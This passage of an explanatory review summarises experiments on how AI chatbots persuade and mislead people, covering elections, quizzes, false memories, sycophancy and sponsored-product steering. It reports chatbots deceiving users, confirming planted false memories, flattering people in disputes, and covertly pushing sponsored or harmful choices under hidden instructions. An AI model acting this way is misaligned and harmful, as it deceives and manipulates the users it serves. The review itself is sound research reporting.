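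Of the strategies tested, chatbots were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. This moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbots were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than that basic instruction.

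The chatbots that made more factual claims also got more of them wrong. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was 62 per cent when its instructions stressed information and 78 per cent otherwise. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. They also estimate that 30 per cent of the claims made under those settings would be inaccurate.

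### Voters, quiz takers and champion debaters

People have firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies. Before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, 2025). Preferences moved by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift remained after 41 days. When 501 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, the shifts ranged from about 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. The researchers found similar patterns in Canada and Poland, though the size of the shifts differed.

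A three-point shift would not necessarily swing a close election. One of the journal's referees pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 will still vote the same way. The chatbots' accuracy is perhaps a greater concern. According to Nature Asia (2025), chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who also refereed the paper, suggest that chatbots may spread errors unevenly, even when told to be truthful, because of imbalances in the models' knowledge.

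Political opinions have no agreed correct answers, so it is hard to say when a chatbot has made someone's view worse. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; often cited as Schoenegger et al.) avoided this problem by using a quiz. The researchers recruited 888 people to answer ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

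People working alone got 70 per cent of the questions right. Claude raised this to 82 per cent when it argued for the right answer and cut it to 55 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising the score to 78 per cent and cutting it to 62 per cent.

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the humans in getting people to choose its answer, but lost about a point of that lead with each question. The decline came mostly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it later followed its advice 61 per cent of the time instead of 73. So they were still vigilant, but they had to know some answers already to notice that it was misleading them. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was no better than the human persuaders overall, though it was better at misleading people.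 *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of seven earlier studies in which AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average.

Newer models have since out-persuaded much stronger opponents. For *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters shifted people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI remained more persuasive even after the debaters had eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have said in their place. But when the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per reply and made it wait about a minute and a half before answering, it did no better than the coached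 debaters.

### Do facts or tricks do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI is more persuasive than people because it can supply more information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed to human speed. Both people and chatbots persuaded more when they made more claims. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned. These ratings fell about twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

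This is good evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the facts. Slowing the AI made its replies shorter as well as less informative, and an instruction to provide information may also change a chatbot's tone. Long, detailed answers might persuade people partly by looking well researched, as Maynard's hypothesis would predict. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare answers of the same length and confidence that contain different numbers of facts.

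Liu and colleagues found tentative evidence that confident wording is more persuasive. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than the human persuaders did, and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. When the researchers controlled for these words, message length no longer clearly predicted success. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the wording, and DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but persuaded fewer people.

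People may also resist arguments less when they come from a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which every participant discussed a matter of opinion with a language model, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. In the experiment on conspiracy beliefs that ScienceUpFirst describes, the chatbot changed people's beliefs whether or not they thought it was human. Perhaps it matters less whether people think they are talking to an AI when there is evidence to discuss, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

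Rosenberg's theory that chatbots persuade by adapting to each reply has only mixed support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, but this could be partly because a conversation has room for more facts. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that neither interactive nor customised messages clearly did better than a generic one.

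The number of claims is therefore the best available explanation of why AI is more persuasive than humans. It explains less about why people accept those claims. Confidence, apparent expertise and a reluctance to argue could all play a part.

### When facts manipulate

If chatbots persuade mainly with facts, "manipulation" might seem the wrong word. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* likewise attributes the effects on voters less to psychological manipulation than to accumulated factual claims. On this view, the sleepless customer is better off with a chatbot that gives her twenty facts about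 the supplements than with one that keeps bringing up her interview.

Costello and colleagues are less reassuring, arguing that claims only have to look like facts to persuade people, because people can't check them during a conversation. The right answer depends on what sort of claims the chatbot makes.

A chatbot that invents evidence is deceiving people, however informative it sounds, but the inventions may not make it much more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Yet telling GPT-4o to be accurate did weaken its case for conspiracy theories. This is probably because facts can be found to support either side of most policy questions, while few support a false conspiracy theory. If so, fabrication would add most to a chatbot's persuasiveness when few facts support its position.

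True claims can mislead too. When standard GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory, it raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Simon's test is hard to apply here because people can inspect the facts they hear but not the ones the chatbot left out. Noggle's account would count this as manipulation if the chatbot was trying to induce a mistaken belief. Klenk's would count any chatbot that gives reasons only because they persuade as manipulative. That may include most of the chatbots in these experiments, even those that debunked conspiracy theories.

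Chatbots also make claims, true or false, that listeners have no practical way to check. GPT-4o made about 35 claims in a five- or six-minute conversation, roughly one every ten seconds. The rules forbade quiz takers from looking anything up. In such conditions people have to judge the speaker instead, and Costello's participants did this badly. They rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies about as unbiased as the one that debunked them, even though the consent form had warned everyone that some information might be inaccurate.

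Persuasion is not manipulative just because it uses many facts. A legal brief may contain hundreds, but the other side gets weeks to answer it. People in the experiments had little time to check the chatbot's claims and no opponent to point out what was missing, so a chatbot could mislead them without using any psychological trick.

### From paid conversations to ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid participants to have a short conversation on a subject the researchers wanted them to discuss. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Researchers then mostly asked participants what they believed, usually just after the conversation. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Costello and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, since it should have affected what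 people said they would share as much as what they said they believed. They did not contact participants again, so nobody knows how long the new conspiracy beliefs would have lasted without a correction.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied AI persuasion in everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 Americans used for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

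The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign would have shifted it by 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

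Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. But even the users who did receive its arguments changed their views by only an estimated 0.07 standard deviations. In a typical hidden attempt, the sentences that named basic income totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so the weak result fits the theory that chatbots need to present a lot of information to persuade people. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

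Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right for a chatbot that has to slip politics into conversations about other things, though a company could use more forceful instructions or train the model to persuade. The conclusion is less reassuring for the sleepless customer, because she asks about the supplements herself and the shop's chatbot doesn't have to bring them up.

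## Experiments that isolate a single weakness

A persuasive chatbot usually combines several things, such as facts, fluent prose, a friendly manner and perhaps some agreement with what the person already thought. To find out whether one of these affects what people believe, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. For example, the sleepless customer could hear the same claim about the fast supplement from a chatty chatbot or a curt one. Several teams have run experiments roughly like this, though in most of them something else changed too.

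### A friendly manner

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) gave false health advice to 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the assistant one question from a list and got a wrong answer. Some answers were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Liao and Sundar randomly varied how conversational the assistant was, and people trusted the more conversational version more.

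The researchers suggest that people are normally biased against machines, which they think of as mechanical and incapable of human judgement, and that a chatty manner stops this thought from coming to mind. But they randomised only the manner, not whether people had the thought, so something else about a chatty reply could explain the result.

False claims may sound more credible in any conversation, with or without a machine. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, people read the same health texts presented as a chatbot dialogue, an online article or a forum discussion. They found false texts more credible as a chatbot dialogue than as an article. The forum produced similar results and received the highest ratings overall. This fits fairly well with Maynard's hypothesis that people judge chatbots by habits they learned with other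 people. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, participants also found conversational agents more credible than static text, partly because they felt that someone was there, although they only watched or listened to another person's searches.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects how much people agree with it. They asked 199 people six difficult factual questions and showed them answers, three right and three wrong, from either a neutral chatbot or a warm one that used emojis. People agreed with the warm chatbot more when it was wrong. They also agreed with it more when it was right, but that difference could have been due to chance. If both differences are real, warmth makes people more likely to accept answers in general, not worse at telling right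 ones from wrong. The two chatbots differed only mildly in warmth, with participants rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one 5.7.

Both teams also looked at what happened when people could check the AI's answers. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a warning icon and others a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some could ignore the button, while others had to click it to continue. According to Penn State's account of the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the icon alone was not enough to lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the option did so. People who choose to click may already be suspicious, so the button may not be the only cause of their lower trust. A fairer test is to compare everyone who had to click with everyone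 who had no button.

Ordinary users rarely have a button that tells them whether an answer is right. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some people always checked and others never did, and this depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the answer they got. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more pages were not clearly more likely to get the question right. They may have searched more on the questions they found harder, which would hide some of the benefit of searching. Even so, being able to search seems to protect people much less than a reliable check would.

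### Memories of a robbery

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that leading questions can change what witnesses remember. Elizabeth Loftus, a pioneer of that research, helped test whether chatbots make the problem worse. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, in which 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery.

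A quarter of them then took a memory test without being interviewed. The rest first answered 25 questions, five of which assumed something false. One question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. One group answered on a form, another answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and a third answered a chatbot running GPT-4, which commented on their answers. The table gives the share of the five false details that people in each group later reported as true.

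| How people answered the leading questions | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No leading questions | 10.8 per cent | 20.4 per cent |
| Form | 21.6 per cent | 29.2 per cent |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 per cent | 28.4 per cent |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4 per cent | 36.8 per cent |

The same-day difference between the form and the scripted chatbot could have been chance, so asking the questions in a chat window did little by itself. The GPT-4 chatbot's comments on witnesses' answers mattered more. When a witness accepted a false detail, the chatbot confirmed it, added to it and praised the witness's attention. It also disputed correct answers. One participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, and the chatbot replied that this did not match its records. The participant later reported having seen the tattoo. Chan and colleagues partly blame sycophancy for the false memories, but in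 this exchange the chatbot contradicted the participant.

The experiment therefore shows the effect of false feedback from an apparent authority, which may not require AI. A human interviewer with the same instructions, or a form that printed the same comments, might have worked as well. Some participants may also have repeated what the chatbot told them without remembering seeing it. They thought they were talking to an AI police chatbot, and people who believe the police have records have a reason to defer to them. The researchers asked participants what they had seen, and the false reports lasted a week, but someone who believed the chatbot without remembering the event could have given the same answers both times. Over that week, the gap between the GPT-4 group and the group that had no interview shrank from about 26 points to 16, because the group without an interview made more mistakes.

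*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, used subtler errors. Among 180 participants, a misleading summary increased false memories, and a misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. This makes the original result more believable, though a test by an unconnected laboratory would be stronger evidence. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* points out that the researchers tested memory straight away, on an article that had no personal importance to the readers. People may be harder to mislead about events in their own lives, or about things they can look up elsewhere.

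### Explanations that sound reasoned

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an explanation adds to the influence of an AI's false verdict. In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI gave its own verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and people could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, was holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI argued that the headline was true by describing a bus tour for an abortion campaign.

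A deliberately wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32, less than half as much. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and lowered it more when they came with an explanation.

Older psychological research found that even poor explanations can sway people. Danry and colleagues checked whether each explanation would, if true, establish the verdict. For false headlines, explanations that failed this test left belief 0.35 points lower than those that passed, about as much as having an explanation had added. For true headlines, the difference could have been due to chance. People evidently paid some attention to the argument. The researchers conclude that teaching logic could help. It would help people reject invalid arguments, but when an argument is valid and its premise is false, they have to check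 the premise.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. They had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that people start out leaning towards the truth, which leaves lies more room to move their ratings. For example, if someone rates a false headline at 2, an honest AI can lower that rating by only one point, while a lying AI can raise it by three.

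Participants read one short explanation per headline and couldn't question it. In a real conversation, a user could challenge a weak premise, and the chatbot could offer another one. The explanations also came from GPT-3, a much older model than people use now, although the researchers had selected the most coherent ones.

### Being told you are right

Chatbots side with people in personal disputes more often than other people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how this affects users. In two of them, participants read about a quarrel adapted from an online forum and imagined being the person whom forum members had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel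 of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

On a seven-point scale, people who discussed their own quarrel with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who talked to the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels: 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to mend things. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a critical AI reply, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one.

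Cheng and colleagues ruled out some explanations. In one of the imagined quarrels, they varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like, which made no clear difference to people's judgements. In the other, they told some people that a human had written the reply. People trusted the supposed human more, but sycophancy affected their judgements just as much when they thought the reply came from an AI, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not have helped them.

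It is less clear which chatbot changed how sure people were. One took the user's side and the other opposed it, so the difference between the two groups could come from flattery making people surer, criticism making them less sure, or both. The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot because participants often read neutral replies as approval. A group that talked to no one would have helped by showing how sure people are without a conversation.

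Agreement from an adviser who seems impartial is evidence that you were right, and people may have changed their judgement for that reason rather than because they liked being agreed with. Sycophancy had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, which suggests that they were treating its agreement as evidence. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person less, so users heard a one-sided case. People did rate these replies as better and were 13 per cent more willing to go back for similar advice, but liking the replies probably matters more later, when people choose which adviser to consult again.

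These experiments measured what people intended to do, and the researchers deliberately kept to fairly minor conflicts. Nobody followed up to see who apologised.

### Messages fitted to the person

The shop's chatbot uses information about the customer's interview. Researchers disagree about how much such personal information helps persuade people. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements and appeals to suit particular personalities or values, and readers found the messages that suited them more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. The model was clearly more persuasive than human opponents when it was given a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and politics, but its advantage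 was unclear without them.

Argyle and colleagues found no benefit from tailoring messages to the reader in two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. The persuasive messages typically moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, whether or not GPT-4 had tailored them. In another version, the model drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds instead of arguing, which was often the least effective approach.

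Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Matz and colleagues relied largely on readers' reactions to the messages, and people warm to an advertisement written for someone like them more easily than they change their minds about immigration. Salvi and colleagues compared both versions of GPT-4 with people. Only one version clearly beat them, but this doesn't establish that the two versions differed from each other.

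The teams also personalised different things. Argyle and colleagues found that their personalised and generic messages made much the same core arguments and differed mainly in presentation. They had wanted this, because it kept the quality of the arguments constant. Their experiment therefore tested whether people prefer the same case in wording that suits them, but not whether an AI can find the one argument that would move a particular person. An AI that debates freely has more chance to find that argument.

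Finally, their experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. A smaller benefit is possible, and Hackenburg and colleagues found one of 0.4 points. The evidence suggests that knowing someone's age and party adds little to persuasion on political questions. It is weak evidence about the interview, which reveals what the customer is currently afraid of. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that information that is harder to obtain might have a larger effect.

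### Who is easier to sway

Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor of how strongly a chatbot influences people. In the fact-checking experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Danry and colleagues found that trust strengthened the effect of a wrong verdict given without an explanation, but not the additional effect of including one. Positive attitudes to AI also made sycophancy more effective in one of the imagined quarrels, which fits what Costello and colleagues found about trust and conspiracy theories. The false-memory experiment showed no clear link. But several of these teams measured trust after the experiment, when being persuaded could already have raised it.

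Familiarity with chatbots seems to protect people somewhat. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot gave wrong answers. People who had used chatbots less formed more false memories of the robbery, but so did people with more experience of AI in general. These two kinds of experience probably overlap a lot, so the opposite results are hard to interpret.

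People who said they knew a lot about a false headline's topic believed it more after a deceptive explanation, and those who felt familiar with a question's topic were more likely to answer it wrong when the chatbot did. These results give some support to Maynard's suspicion that confident users are at greater risk. In both cases, though, people rated themselves after seeing the claim, and a convincing answer can make a subject feel familiar.

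The experiments mostly found no clear effect of age or education. Neither clearly affected false memories, and demographic traits did not clearly change the effects of sycophancy. Costello and colleagues found educated people only slightly harder to sway. Danry and colleagues measured people's habit of thinking twice, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and high scorers were not clearly better protected. Age may matter indirectly, because older participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment knew less about chatbots. However, the researchers left age out of their main analysis.

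These null results are weak evidence about the effects of old age. The false-memory experiment had only 50 people in each group, too few to detect modest differences between younger and older adults. Most participants came from online panels, and their average age was 38 in the sycophancy experiments and 39 in the headline experiment.

These experiments provide no evidence on whether loneliness or cognitive decline makes people easier to mislead, though there are reasons to expect that both do. A lonely person may have nobody else to ask whether she was in the wrong, and someone with a failing memory has fewer memories to check a false suggestion against. But people who can answer online questions for half an hour and pass the attention checks are unlikely to have dementia. A useful study would have to recruit through clinics or home-care services, test memory and loneliness before anyone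 talked to a chatbot, and then compare how much the same false answer changed each group's beliefs.

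## Experiments on decisions, money and political action

Several teams have measured what people choose, spend or sign after talking to a chatbot, usually one with a goal they didn't know about, because what people do doesn't always follow from what they believe. The shop wants the sleepless customer to buy the fast supplement, whatever she believes about supplements. She might buy it without having changed her mind, or agree with everything the shop's chatbot says and buy nothing.

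### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, so someone unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. One group used a search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and which books it favoured. The last column gives the average share of correct answers, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

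| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly detected |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8 per cent | 3.6 per cent |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 per cent | 17.9 per cent |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 per cent | 35.1 per cent |
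| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7 per cent | 9.5 per cent |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot had little effect by itself on how many people chose sponsored books. Telling the chatbot to persuade people increased that number greatly, and fewer than a quarter of the people it talked to reported any bias. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but far more people still chose sponsored books with the chatbot than with the search page.

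The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could have been chance. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the results are also consistent with a reduction of about 12 points, and because the researchers tested the warning and labels on a separate group of people two weeks later. More than half of those who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned from the label that a book was sponsored, but that it didn't help them see the chatbot's descriptions as sales talk. Similarly, a customer who knows which supplement the seller prefers may still not realise that the chatbot is playing down the other one.

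The chatbots' descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average than those of the other books, which they often described flatly or with caveats. Conversations with more of these tactics were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice. The chatbots rarely made things up. The researchers did not randomise the tactics, so something else about the conversations could explain the pattern.

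It is less clear how much the steering harmed participants. They could swap their book for a dollar, and about two-thirds did, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean the chatbots created genuine conviction. But most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, so they may have been easy to steer because the choice hardly mattered to them. This resembles Mercier's example of advertisements that move people between nearly identical brands. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

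In an earlier experiment, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 British participants ask GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami and say which they would buy (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024). They secretly instructed the chatbot to favour one novel without lying. About 36 per cent of participants would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other novel. The steering also worked on participants who noticed it, though probably a little less well.

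In that experiment 61 per cent noticed, far more than among the e-book readers. However, Werner and colleagues had told everyone that the chatbot worked for a seller who wanted to sell some books more than others, and they offered a bonus for guessing correctly whether it was steering. Favouritism is also easier to spot when there are only two books to compare. Real shoppers are probably closer to the e-book readers in how often they notice.

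In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot that worked personalised advertisements into its answers. Even with a disclosure, 49 per cent of participants noticed no advertisements. Participants rated the answers containing advertisements as more credible and helpful than ordinary answers when there was no disclosure, but found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when there was one. A company that sells advertising in its chatbot, as OpenAI began to do in 2026, therefore has a reason to keep disclosures easy to miss.

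Shoppers may have a simple defence against chatbots instructed to favour a sponsored product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short requests that users could add to their questions, and the best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. No people took part, so we don't know whether shoppers would think to add such a request or would choose better if they did. But a table has to give each product the same columns, which should make it harder for a chatbot to neglect the products it isn't promoting.

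### A hidden goal, with and without a list of tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people choices with one clearly best option and three bad ones. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker. The bad options were a probable scam, an expensive model with features the buyer didn't need, and a cheap one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend, where the bad options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

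Each person rated the four options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The neutral version of the chatbot tried to help. The manipulative version earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for either of two others, and none for the best one. A third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

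In the product scenarios, people switched to a bad option in 61 per cent of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 60 per cent with the one that also had the list of tactics. With the neutral chatbot, the figure was 28 per cent in the paper's results but 36 in its abstract. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42, 42 and 13 per cent. So the list made no clear difference to people's decisions. It may have made the manipulation easier to notice, since 29 per cent of those who discussed products with the chatbot that had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13 per cent for the manipulative chatbot without it. These groups had only about 40 people each.

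Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to drive harm, but the chatbot without the list of tactics had more than an objective. It also had the user's personality traits and instructions to consider the weaknesses that go with them before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o's training data had also included plenty about guilt and flattery. The experiment therefore shows that someone who wants a chatbot to manipulate users doesn't need to give it a list of tactics, which is worrying, but it can't show that the tactics themselves are useless.

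People moved to the best product in 32 per cent of cases with the neutral chatbot, compared with about 5 per cent with either manipulative version. Part of that gap therefore comes from the neutral chatbot's good advice, and part may come from the manipulation. We can't tell how much each contributed, because nobody in the experiment decided without a chatbot. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may be less careful with an imaginary budget than with their own.

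### Chatbots against one-sided cards

A much larger set of experiments used real money and included a choice similar to the sleepless customer's. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, investment and health) and three countries (the United States, the United Kingdom and India). The chatbot was Gemini 3 Pro.

Every participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the investment experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they picked a complaint (poor sleep, poor digestion or inflammation) and rated their preference between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer drawbacks.

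The researchers then split people at random into three groups. The first group talked to a chatbot that had a secret goal, such as promoting one of the supplements, and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. The second group's chatbot also had a secret goal, but was instructed to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. The third group had no chatbot and turned over six one-sided cards. For the fast-acting sleeping tablet, the cards carried three glowing reviews of it ("Out cold in 15 minutes!") and three complaints about its rival. The experiments therefore compared chatbots with biased written information, and don't show how either compares with balanced information.

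Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it. They could agree to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus for a campaign group. In the other experiments, they could ask to speak to an adviser, stake a small bonus on their investment strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but people learned this only at the end. The percentages in the table are calculated from the paper's counts. The first three rows include only people who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards.

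| What people did | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot with a goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Changed their preferred fund | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Changed their preferred supplement | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Gave up money for a campaign group | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Staked money on their strategy | 52 | 60 | 62 |
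| Gave up money for a supplement | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The chatbots had the most influence over investment. They also influenced people on policy, though the difference in donations could have been due to chance. But the investment measure was whether people staked money on whichever strategy they ended up with, so the result may show that talking through a plan makes people more confident in it.

In the health experiments, the chatbot that had only a goal did worse than the cards. Among people who had no preference or already leaned towards the supplement being promoted, 50 per cent of those who talked to the chatbot became much more favourable to the supplement, compared with 58 per cent of those who read the cards (odds ratio 0.73). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health may have made it stick closely to its script. Participants found it repetitive and rated its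 knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, while the investment and policy chatbots scored above 4. The cards were also unusually persuasive in these experiments, perhaps because people took them for reviews by other users.

Participants in India also gave different results from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, they were more likely to commit to an action or spend money, even though fewer of them became surer of their view. These comparisons pool people who talked to a chatbot with people who read cards, so they show that responses to the whole exercise vary by country, but not where chatbots are most manipulative. That variation is a good reason to repeat such tests locally.

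The researchers used a language model to check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and attacks on another group. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent from the chatbot given only a goal, which used them without being asked. Although the first chatbot used the tactics about three times as often, there was no clear difference in how many people changed sides on a policy or agreed to sign.

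This is the main evidence that propensity does not predict efficacy, and it applies only to policy. In the health experiments, 55 per cent of people changed their preferred supplement when the chatbot was told to use manipulative tactics, compared with 41 per cent when it was not. The instruction also increased the share of investors who moved much further towards a fund they already preferred. Nobody counted the tactics in those conversations, so we can't say whether they were responsible. Participants also found the health chatbot more helpful and knowledgeable when it had been told to manipulate them, possibly just because it was more engaging.

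### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The petitions were real, unlike those in the DeepMind experiments, and covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. After a chat of about seven minutes, people could go to a separate page and sign with their name and email address, agreeing to receive messages from the campaign. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. A comparison group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

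The persuasive chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They had a smaller effect on donations. In the first experiment, people gave the campaign about 8 pence more of their bonus, and in the second they were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25-pence donation to it.

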